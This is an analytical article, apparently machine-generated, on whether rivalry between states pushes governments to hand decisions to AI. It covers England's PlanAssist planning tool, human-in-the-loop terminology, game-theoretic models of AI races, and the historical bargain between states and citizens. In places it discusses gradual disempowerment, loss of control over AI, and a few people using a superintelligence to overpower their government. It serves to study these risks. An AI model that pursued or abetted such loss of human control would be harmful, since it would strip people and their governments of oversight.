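# Competition between states as a driver of handing decisions to AI systems

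## The claim that rivalry pushes states to hand decisions to AI

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that competition between states for economic growth and military power leads governments to hand decisions to AI systems sooner, and in more areas, than they would without rivals. The claim covers decisions as different as choosing a target in war and approving a building permit. It also bears on where companies build data centres, because a government that relies on AI also depends on the machines that run it.

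### One decision, with less and less of a human part

Building permits are a convenient example because public authorities publish a lot about how they handle them. Suppose a family in Barnet, in north London, wants to convert its loft. Traditionally, a council planning officer reads the drawings, looks up the local and national rules, checks for protected trees and historic buildings, reads the neighbours' objections, and approves or refuses the application. In England this takes eight weeks on average, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. The City of Seattle reports that a median application for "middle housing" (small multi-unit buildings such as duplexes) goes through 3.7 rounds of plan review before approval.

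AI changes this procedure least when it only gives advice. In *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes*, the Canadian city of Kingston describes an advisory tool that screens applications for houses and garages and flags problems early. The tool does not approve applications, and qualified staff check every one.

In England, planners in Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing PlanAssist in May 2026, a tool that Google DeepMind and the British firm Faculty built for the government. According to *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, from the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, PlanAssist checks that the documents are complete, compares the plans with heritage restrictions and planning rules, looks for objections from neighbours, and drafts a report with references, which the officer can edit before deciding. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) says in *Using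 AI to support planning decisions* (2026) that the officer "remains the key decision maker", but the officer now starts from a recommendation. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026) repeats the Telegraph's description of a tool that will suggest decisions on routine applications.

In the first of the two remaining stages, supervision, the software would issue permits by itself while an officer watched and occasionally stopped one. In the second, the family would get its answer in seconds and nobody at the council would look at the case. MHCLG rules out both stages and promises that a human officer will always take part. But its long-term goal is "near instant processing for routine decisions", and it is hard to see how an officer could read a report carefully in that time.

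*Delegation* means giving an AI system a decision, or so much of the work of preparing it that human approval adds little. A council can therefore delegate a decision even if an officer still signs it. It is unclear whether the three English councils have done so. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, a post on Google DeepMind's blog, put the saving in assessment time at up to 58%, and OKDIARIO cites the company's figure that officers approved more than 70% of the reports unchanged. The approval rate could be high because the reports were good or because officers checked them inattentively. Neither the company nor the ministry has published how many cases the trial covered or how many errors the tool made. A better test of the officers' checking would be to include some faulty reports and count how many they catch.

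For reasons unrelated to AI, committees of elected councillors in England can no longer decide householder applications, such as those for loft conversions. Officers alone must decide them since 31 October 2026, according to the law firm Thomson Snell & Passmore's *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* (2026), so the officer who reviews the draft is now the last human check.

Military writers use two terms for the human's role. A *human in the loop* must approve each action, while a *human on the loop* watches and can stop actions that the system takes by itself. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* gives the example of the Patriot air-defence system, which can select targets on its own but will not fire until an operator presses a "Confirm" button. That operator is in the loop, as is the planning officer in Barnet. PlanAssist is a *decision-support system*, software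 that ranks, recommends or drafts a decision which a person formally takes. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" are less exact than they look. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, describes an air-to-air missile that a pilot launches after identifying a hostile aircraft. The missile then finds the aircraft with its own radar and works out the interception. Whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop ends with the launch or with the hit. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a lawyer's remark that operators can run the same system with a human in, on or out of the loop, as they prefer. A government can thus delegate more by changing a setting, which outsiders will struggle to observe. Even when a person supervises the system, they may have little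 influence on the outcome. The Future of Life Institute quotes a Human Rights Watch definition under which supervision can be so limited that people are effectively "out-of-the-loop".

### What a data centre does

Tools like PlanAssist run on remote computers in data centres, which are buildings that house large numbers of computers and provide their power, cooling and network links. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Centers In The UK* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom has more than 520 data centres, with a total capacity of around 2 gigawatts that is expected to exceed 6 gigawatts by 2030. *Compute* is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

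A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what output follows from a given input. In training, computers repeatedly run large amounts of text, images or other data through the model, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly. Training the largest models takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Because the chips must constantly exchange results, developers prefer to put them at one site or a few closely linked sites. The trained model is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it to any data centre with suitable chips.

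Running a model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. Each loft conversion that PlanAssist assesses uses some compute, and a thousand use about a thousand times as much. A state can keep using a model after losing access to the site where it was trained, but if the state loses the data centres that run the model, the service stops until it finds other chips and a copy of the weights. Two parties can cut off access to a data centre. The *host state* is the country where the data centre stands, and it has police and courts there. The *operator* is the company that runs the data centre. It controls the machines and may have its headquarters in a third country.

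Compute also substitutes for staff. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, while an AI system can be copied for the price of the computing resources. A government that trusts such systems can therefore use more chips to do the work of additional clerks, analysts or target officers.

### The argument step by step

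AI gives the states that use it faster growth or stronger armed forces. A state that requires a person to take part in each decision gets less of this benefit, because people are slow and cost money, so it loses power relative to rivals that have dropped the requirement. Governments foresee this, so they attract *AI capital* (investment in data centres, chips, power supply and AI firms), try to keep it from rivals, and hand more decisions to AI.

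Kulveit and colleagues make this claim as part of a broader argument about gradual disempowerment, their name for the loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces people in running them, without any sudden takeover. They argue that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI would weaken that need. Among the reasons governments might adopt AI anyway, they list geopolitical competition first. Countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation could be at a significant disadvantage to states willing to give AI systems more power. They add that whoever moves first in military applications, economic planning or diplomatic strategy gains most, which rewards early and aggressive adoption. The passage is a forecast based on earlier books and reports, and it contains no case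 of a state that delegated a decision because a rival had done so.

The paper applies the same reasoning to companies: a firm that maintains strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. The parallel is loose, because a firm that cannot compete goes bankrupt, while a state that grows more slowly than its neighbour can carry on for generations. Competition between states therefore works mainly through what governments fear, and they can overestimate or underestimate the danger. *Reentering the Loop*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, makes a military version of the argument that depends heavily on its premise: if the survival of states depends on autonomous technology, they will use it, even if that takes humans out of the loop.

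Some writers describe this fear as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond in kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the AI race this way and warns that an arms race could end with humanity losing control of AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) presents a qualitative model of two nations that each try to build up AI capacity. Once an arms race begins in the model, each nation has a reason to stop the other from closing its gaps.

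The argument can fail at several steps. Removing the human helps only if human review is what slows the process down. An officer who spends an hour on each report will approve seven or eight a day however fast the software drafts them, so as the software gets faster, review accounts for more of the remaining delay. But if an army is waiting for ammunition, faster approval gains nothing. A state that delegates to an unreliable system may also end up weaker than one that waited. Finally, a government can court data centres and bar its rivals from buying chips while still requiring a person to approve every strike, so evidence that states compete for AI capital does not prove that they delegate decisions because of it.

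### Other reasons to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues name two further incentives, both of which would exist even if there were only one state. One is administrative efficiency. AI systems can work around the clock, apply rules consistently and put new regulations into effect almost at once. They may be expensive to introduce but cheaper than officials in the long run. English planning is a good example. MHCLG justifies its tool by citing the months that residents wait, the hours that officers spend on paperwork and the target of 1.5 million new homes, and it mentions no foreign competitor.

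The other incentive is control over officials and citizens. Human officials take bribes, build power bases and sometimes refuse orders for reasons of conscience. An AI system does none of these things if the government really controls it. It also makes surveillance of citizens cheaper and more thorough. These advantages give a ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion good reason to automate the police before the air defences.

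Corporate lobbying is a fourth possible explanation. Companies that build AI gain from weak regulation and government contracts whether or not a rival state exists. On this view, commercial interests drive policy, and rivalry is used to justify it. The *race argument* holds that a country must adopt or drop some policy because a rival would otherwise win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this argument as a political tool that restrains regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the United States should "outrace" China in innovation and spare its developers European-style rules.

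The effects of rivalry between states and of lobbying are hard to separate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant remarks that race dynamics increase lobbying for deregulation. The survey's definition of competitive dynamics covers both AI developers and "state-like actors", so a high score for that risk doesn't show which kind of competition the experts had in mind. Governments might also be easy to persuade because, according to *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), they already want to remove anything that could hinder national power. Where that is true, rivalry acts partly through lobbying, so a study that subtracts the effect of lobbying will underestimate the effect of rivalry.

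### Telling the explanations apart

If rivalry pushes governments to hand decisions to AI, we would expect them to hand over more decisions where rivalry is stronger and fewer where rivals agree to limits. We would expect different patterns if the other explanations were right.

| Explanation | Where delegation should go furthest | If rivals agree to limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | States with strong rivals, and the agencies that face those rivals | It slows or stops |
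| Administrative efficiency | Offices with many routine cases and too few staff | Little changes |
| Control | Police, surveillance, and services whose staff the government distrusts | Little changes |
| Corporate lobbying | Areas where AI firms have most to sell and the best access to officials | Little changes, though firms lose a useful argument |

The comparison is difficult because the United States and China are each other's chief rivals in AI and also have the strongest AI industries, which makes it hard to separate the effect of rivalry from the effects of technical skill and corporate influence. Agreements can also be misleading evidence, because states may sign limits on things they never much wanted to do. Comparisons within one country are more informative. They could look at the same government before and after relations with a rival worsen, or at two agencies with similar workloads,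 only one of which has a foreign opponent. Even a clear result would not settle how much rivalry matters, since it may only lead states to hand over decisions a few years earlier than they would have done anyway for efficiency.

No single kind of evidence can settle whether rivalry pushes states to hand decisions to AI. A formal model such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, can show that delegation follows from certain payoffs, but we need observation to tell whether governments face those payoffs. We know how some historical cases turned out, but they are few and involved other technologies. Figures on the location and ownership of data centres record what firms and governments did, but not why. Officials give their motives in published strategies, but an official who wants a bigger budget has reason to mention the rival whether or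 not the rival prompted the plan.

Reports from recent wars provide the evidence closest to the decisions that matter most. But they often come from armies and manufacturers with an interest in what is reported, and war involves secrecy and haste as well as rivalry. Experimenters can isolate the effect of rivalry by assigning it at random, but they study volunteers or language models rather than cabinets. Civil administration provides a comparison group. If tax offices and planning departments delegate to AI as quickly as armies do, rivalry explains less than proponents of the claim think.

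## What formal models of rivalry between states predict

A formal model reduces a conflict to a few players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under each combination of choices. Game theorists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Researchers can use such models to work out what governments would have to want or fear for competition with a rival to make them hand decisions to AI systems.

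### A two-state example

The following example is an original illustration, not a published model. Two hostile states own similar AI systems for approving military targets. Each state can keep meaningful human review or delegate the decision to its system. A state that delegates alone acts faster than its rival and gains g, while the rival loses l. If both delegate, neither is faster, so neither effect occurs. Delegation also causes accidents. Each state that delegates suffers expected harm c from its own system's errors and imposes expected harm e on the other state, for instance when the system mistakes an exercise for an attack.

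| A state's own payoff | Rival keeps review | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps review | 0 | −l − e |
| It delegates | g − c | −c − e |

If the rival keeps its reviewers, a state is better off delegating when g is larger than c. If the rival delegates, the state is better off delegating when l is larger than c. The harm e does not affect the choice, because the state suffers it from the rival's system whether or not it delegates.

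The type of game therefore depends on how c compares with g and l. In these three cases e is 1, and each state gets 0 if both keep their reviewers.

| g | l | c | Delegating alone | Being left behind | Both delegate | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −6 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −1 | −6 | −4 | Assurance game |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | −2 | −6 | −7 | Restraint is always best |

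When g and l both exceed c, each state does better by delegating, whether or not the other does. Both then end up with −4, although both would get 0 if neither delegated. A mutual promise not to delegate does not help, because either state would gain 1 by breaking it. A penalty of more than 1 for delegating would remove that gain.

When g < c < l, the states are in an *assurance game*, in which each prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. There are two equilibria, one in which both keep human review and one in which both delegate, and which one occurs depends on trust. Suppose one state estimates the probability that its rival keeps human review as p. Keeping review is then worth −6(1 − p) on average and delegating is worth −p − 4(1 − p), so keeping review is better only if p is above two thirds. The general threshold is (l − c)/(l − g). Even a state that sincerely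 wants mutual restraint will therefore delegate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival has done so.

If c is greater than both g and l, the drawbacks of delegation outweigh its benefits, and a state keeps its reviewers even if its rival does not. In the remaining case, which game theorists call chicken, c is greater than l but less than g. Each state would then like to be the only one to delegate, but would keep its reviewers if its rival delegated first.

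The example also shows when rivalry, rather than efficiency, explains a decision. Suppose delegation saves each state an amount b in salaries and waiting time, whatever its rival does. Then c − b replaces c in every comparison. If b is larger than c, a state would delegate even without a rival. Rivalry can change the decision only if accidents cost more than delegation saves, but by less than the gain or loss at stake between the states.

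### Races to build a powerful system

Most published models deal with building a powerful AI system, not with handing decisions to one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to finish first. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is also the probability that its system works. If the system fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its level of enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

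For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas put the probability of disaster at zero if no team knows any capabilities, including its own. The probability is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Reducing enmity to 0.5 lowers the 42% to 23%. If enmity stays at 1 and no team knows any capabilities, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the probability from zero to 60%. In all these cases, a higher maximum capability makes the race safer, because differences in skill then decide the outcome and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

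Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find total ignorance safest in every case they examine. An ignorant team knows only that the race might be close, and with these numbers that chance is too small to justify cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. If it leads by 0.2, it accepts an 80% risk of disaster, because a more careful leader would tempt the second team to skimp on safety and overtake it. When enmity is low and capability matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

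In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and make two states the players. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 1, a state ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time, and at 10 it wins 99% of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge, so the earlier model's warning against openness applies to a narrower set of races. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate uncertainty about a rival with Einstein, who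 later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models something closer to delegation, because its states choose when to use a risky technology and can wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning. The shared risk is then higher while the laggard is narrowly behind than once it has caught up.

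They also find that work on safety can partly or wholly defeat its purpose, because states that had held back may use the technology once it is safer. The same can happen in the two-state example. With g at 4 and l at 5, suppose engineers cut c, the harm from accidents, from 6 to 3. Both states now delegate, and each goes from a payoff of 0 to −4. AI systems with milder or rarer accidents can therefore leave rivals worse off.

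*The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models one way to limit this competition. The state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other technical discoveries. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, because keeping it serves both states' interests. But when technological leadership brings large rewards, the pact works only for some sizes of the technological gap between them.

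### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the common belief that states face a prisoner's dilemma in racing to build superintelligence, an AI system that would vastly exceed human performance at almost all cognitive tasks. They ask what follows from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and rational and put their survival first. They do not defend either assumption.

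One argument is that a race for a decisive advantage in AI would endanger the states in it. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival finished its AI system. If it stole the technology instead, the leader would lose its lead. A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the leader did win and kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government.

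Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (The paper's table matches these payoffs only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than 11% likely to show restraint too, compared with 67% in the two-state example above. That is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the low threshold depends on the assumed payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, which nobody has measured.

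Another of their examples shows how easily restraint can fail. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it, even though they know it threatens humanity.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a loss of control would have to be for self-interested states to stop racing. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Pausing is assumed to be completely safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far one state leads the other, how much the loser forfeits, and how uncertain the technology is. Unlike the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows the harm from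 losing control to exceed the value of winning.

The formulas in the appendix give two thresholds for evenly matched states. In the table, a cost of 1 means that losing control is as bad as a safe win is good.

| | State pauses if its rival does | State pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
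| Loser gets nothing, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the first threshold, both states are forced to race. Between the two thresholds, they are in an assurance game. Above the second, both pause whatever the other does. The same two states can therefore move from racing to secure restraint only because their leaders come to fear the technology more.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose one state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty is low. If the harm from losing control is set at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. The laggard would join a mutual pause only if the harm reached about 3.6. Like the hostile laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it takes the risk because caution would mean almost certain defeat.

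Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% by judgement, placing it between survey estimates of about 5% for human extinction and 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. At 5%, the first threshold in the table would be 2.9 instead of 1.6. As evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits from 2023 on and the institutes that governments then founded. These are evidence of concern, but not that any government values avoiding the danger more than one and a half times as much as winning. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

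Both sides of this dispute use the same mathematics but disagree about whether a state that raced alone would gain more than it risked. If it would, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust between the rivals is useless without penalties. According to Roussel and colleagues, a 2026 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon covers both cases in one framework, in which the outcome depends on returns during the race and on beliefs about costs and timing.

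An assurance game can still end badly if the players cannot observe each other well. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models AI companies rather than states. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies can observe each other only imperfectly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that the others will give up first.

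### Does hostility change a state's own choice?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also describe the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a positive "rivalry coefficient", ψ. Work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) slows capability growth, so they conclude that competing states will cut alignment to the minimum viable level.

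The conclusion follows from their formula, but it doesn't depend on ψ. If a state raises its own capability from 1 to 2, its security rises by exactly 1, whether ψ is 0.1 or 10. A state with a ψ of zero, which did not care about its rival, would cut alignment just as far, because the formula includes no penalty for accidents. If we added one, the state would stop cutting alignment at the point where one more unit of capability caused one more unit of expected damage, and ψ would not affect that point either. Like e in the two-state example, the rival's capability harms the state, but the state cannot reduce that harm by changing its own system.

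ψ does determine whether the two states regret the race. If both reach a capability of m, each has a security of m(1 − ψ). When ψ is below 1, this grows as m grows, so by their own measure both states are better off for having raced, and there is no dilemma. Only when ψ is above 1 would both prefer to hold back together. Catalini and colleagues require only that ψ be positive. The damage from low alignment appears elsewhere in their paper, as a cost to the economy, but the states in the arms race take no account of it.

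Hostility changes a state's choice only if that choice affects how the rival fares, or if the damage from falling further behind depends on how far behind the state already is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity matters because a team that skimps on safety reduces its rival's chance of winning. If the Catalini formula were curved, so that each further step behind hurt more than the last, a higher ψ would also make extra capability more valuable. But ψ can have the opposite effect. If ψ is above 1 and the rival matches every increase one for one, a state lowers its own security by expanding.

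The formula explains attempts to hold a rival back better than it explains delegation at home. A state that reduces its rival's capability by 1, for example by denying it chips, gains ψ. The more hostile the state, the greater the losses it will accept to impose export controls or keep data centres out of the rival's reach.

### Where the authors disagree

The most important dispute is over how much a state loses by coming second. Katzke and Futerman argue that an advantage would be decisive only if AI made a sudden leap and could disable nuclear deterrents. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match capable people at most cognitive tasks. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they argue that losing the race to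 build it would be much less frightening if it brought no decisive advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts who expect espionage to erase any lead. It adds that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis. To predict behaviour, l should therefore be the loss that leaders expect, even if they are wrong.

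The papers also differ on whether governments understand the danger. Katzke and Futerman assume that they do, while Roussel and colleagues treat that understanding as having grown since 2023. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more doubtful and points out that measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so rivals will judge the balance of power differently. One state's mistake can be enough to prevent restraint. Suppose that in the assurance game above, with g at 2 and l at 5, one state correctly puts the accident cost at 3 while the other puts it at 1. The second state will delegate whatever the first does. If the first state knows this, it will delegate too, because it prefers a payoff of −4 to one of −6.

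Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verifying limits on superintelligence than limits on AI in general. They rely on research by Coe and Vaynman, who explain the rarity of arms control by a trade-off: inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance, but what they see may also reveal military secrets. This problem is smallest for a technology whose military uses are easy to tell apart from civilian ones and that a country has not yet built into its economy and army. A project to build superintelligence would need huge data centres, which rivals could spot from outside. AI in general has neither property, so Katzke and Futerman expect states to fail to control it by treaty.

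### From building AI to delegating decisions

Delegation also lacks both properties. An army can delegate more just by changing a setting, so inspectors would have to look inside its command network. So even if delegation is an assurance game, states would find it harder to reassure each other than Katzke and Futerman's argument about superintelligence suggests. Each side's estimate of p would depend mainly on intelligence reports and on what it thinks of the other government.

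Other differences make delegation less dangerous than a race to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race has a defined finish, which is why states don't race for gross domestic product. Delegation has no defined finish either. A state that automates its supply depots a year later than its rival is a year behind and can usually catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues would call this a contest of low decisiveness, in which states have less reason to sacrifice safety, and openness is more likely to help. Unlike states making a one-off choice, states that delegate in small steps can also respond to each other's steps, provided they notice them.

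In the models of AI development, a disaster harms everyone equally, but an AI system that wrongly approves a building permit or a tax refund harms the country that uses it. In the two-state example, such a system has a high c and an e near zero, so its owner has good reason to be careful even without a treaty. Automated air defence or nuclear warning is closer to the development models, because a mistake could start a war that harms both sides.

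The comparison of c with g and l does carry over, but a government has to make it separately for each kind of decision. No foreign state gains when a planning office takes eight weeks to decide on a loft conversion, so g and l are close to zero and savings alone would have to justify delegation. In missile defence, where a crew may have seconds to react, l could be the loss of a ship or a city. The models therefore predict strong pressure from rivalry in a few fast military tasks and little elsewhere, unless officials believe that slow administration weakens the country as a whole.

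The finding about laggards should also carry over, because it depends only on a state being desperate enough to accept a shared risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automated nuclear decision-making could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, even though several governments have given assurances against it. If so, the first state to remove people from nuclear decisions might be one that fears it is about to lose its deterrent, rather than the one with the best AI.

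## What the history of armies, taxes and automated retaliation shows

For most of modern history, rivalry between states made governments need more people. A king who wanted to match his neighbour's army needed recruits and money, and he got most of both from his own subjects. Many social scientists think those subjects gained votes, schools and public services in return. If they are right, a government that could use AI systems as soldiers and workers would have less reason to keep providing these things.

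### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. Rulers went to war to hold off their rivals, and they built tax offices, courts and police forces to get the men, food, weapons and credit they needed. Where ordinary people resisted strongly, the authorities made concessions, such as guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. No ruler planned this outcome. Taxes and debts rose in wartime and rarely fell back. During the Napoleonic Wars, for example, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income. Tilly says that the essay contains "no evidence worthy of the name".

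In a later essay, *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, Tilly (1995) describes how revolutionary France widened the vote in 1792, when it was at war. Until then, only men who paid enough tax, known as "active" citizens, could vote. The new rules admitted wage-earners without property, largely on the ground that men who had to fight for a government should help elect it. Servants, vagabonds and women still could not vote.

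Many Frenchmen resisted military service. In April 1793, an armed crowd in the village of Seysses, near Toulouse, shouted for the death of the "patriots" because they supported a government that was sending citizens to die. A few years later, almost every district south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed at least 30% of its conscripts as missing. Tilly argues that this resistance produced citizenship, because rulers who could not just take what they needed had to bargain for it.

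France is also a difficult case for the theory. Napoleon conscripted huge armies without holding competitive elections, and near-universal male suffrage returned only in 1848. A government could evidently raise armies without giving the soldiers much say. Tilly accepts that wider citizenship made democracy possible but did not guarantee it, and points out that Mussolini and Hitler also stressed the bonds of citizenship.

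The British reform of 1918 fits the theory better. Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war, and took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. But the Netherlands and Denmark, which stayed neutral, also widened the vote during the war. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski analysed extensions of the suffrage around the world and concluded that poorer men had mostly fought their way into politics, while women gained the vote largely because parties were looking for supporters. If he is right, governments feared revolt at least as much as they needed recruits. AI could weaken the threat of revolt, through better surveillance and automated policing, even in a country that still had a conscript army.

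The evidence that mass armies led to higher taxes on the rich is stronger. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2012) studied inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. They compared changes in top rates over the same years in countries that mobilised large armies and countries that did not, and did the same for countries that widened the vote. They found strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised top rates, and little that wider suffrage did. Their explanation is that fairness makes higher taxes on the rich hard to argue against when the state forces poor men to risk their lives while the rich stay at home and profit from war production.

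If that is correct, ordinary people's argument began to weaken well before AI. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*. They attribute the rise of mass armies to railways, which could move and supply them, and their decline to missiles and other weapons that strike accurately from a distance.

The link between war and a strong state also varied from country to country. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) compared tax revenues in early modern Europe and found that war pressure raised them only where the political regime suited the economy. Critics have called Tilly's theory Eurocentric. Hui, in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking*, replies that Tilly proposed causal mechanisms that can combine in different ways, not a universal law. China's history suggests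 that the bargain depends partly on whether elites can leave. Most of China's major conflicts were rebellions and civil wars, and its elites, unlike European elites, could not easily move to a neighbouring state if the ruler refused their demands.

### Schools often came before votes

Using data on 109 countries over 200 years, Agustina Paglayan (2021) found in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* that democracy had, on average, little or no effect on primary school enrolment. This is evidence against one version of the common claim that schooling is another benefit citizens won from the state. In that version, voters demanded schools, so enrolment should have risen after countries became democratic. Paglayan compared the change in enrolment in democratising countries with the change in countries that stayed undemocratic, and checked whether the trend within each country shifted after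 democratisation.

The reason is mostly timing. Paglayan finds that states took control of primary schooling about a century before they democratised. In three quarters of the countries that became democracies, most children already had access to a primary school before democracy. Democracy did expand schooling where a majority had lacked it, but such cases were rare. According to slides published by the RISE Programme, an education research project, the result for 1945 to 2010 holds under four measures of democracy, including universal male suffrage.

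Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, argues that autocrats used schools to prevent rebellion. Her evidence comes mainly from Europe and Latin America, where governments expanded primary education after civil wars to teach obedience and make another revolt less likely. Chile's central government did this after the civil war of 1859. According to APSIA's *Stories from Our Community*, the study also includes evidence that democracies, including the United States, used schools for this purpose.

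These findings weaken the idea that schools were a reward for citizens' cooperation, but rivalry between states could still help explain why governments provided them. *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) used data from European countries over 150 years and from a larger group since the Second World War. It found that governments invested more in education when they faced military threats, and that democracies responded more strongly. A government may want schools to produce both recruits who can read a manual and pupils who respect authority.

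AI's effect on public schooling would depend on why the state provides it. A state that ran schools to train soldiers and workers could cut them once machines did those jobs, while one that ran them to keep order would keep them or look for a cheaper way to teach loyalty, such as an AI tutor whose lessons the ministry controls. In the second case, citizens might still receive schooling but lose the influence that supposedly came with it.

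### Rentier states

A *rentier state* gets most of its revenue from resources such as oil or from other rents, and little from taxes on its citizens' work. Such states are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Tilly lists domestic taxation, as opposed to revenue from exports, among the conditions for a government to consult its citizens, which implies that rentier states are less likely to consult theirs.

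In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after he allowed for income and other differences, and the pattern was not confined to the Middle East. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross tested three explanations and found at least some support for each. Governments with oil revenue can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, which reduces the demand for representation. They can also spend more on internal security. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the education and specialised jobs that tend to help people organise.

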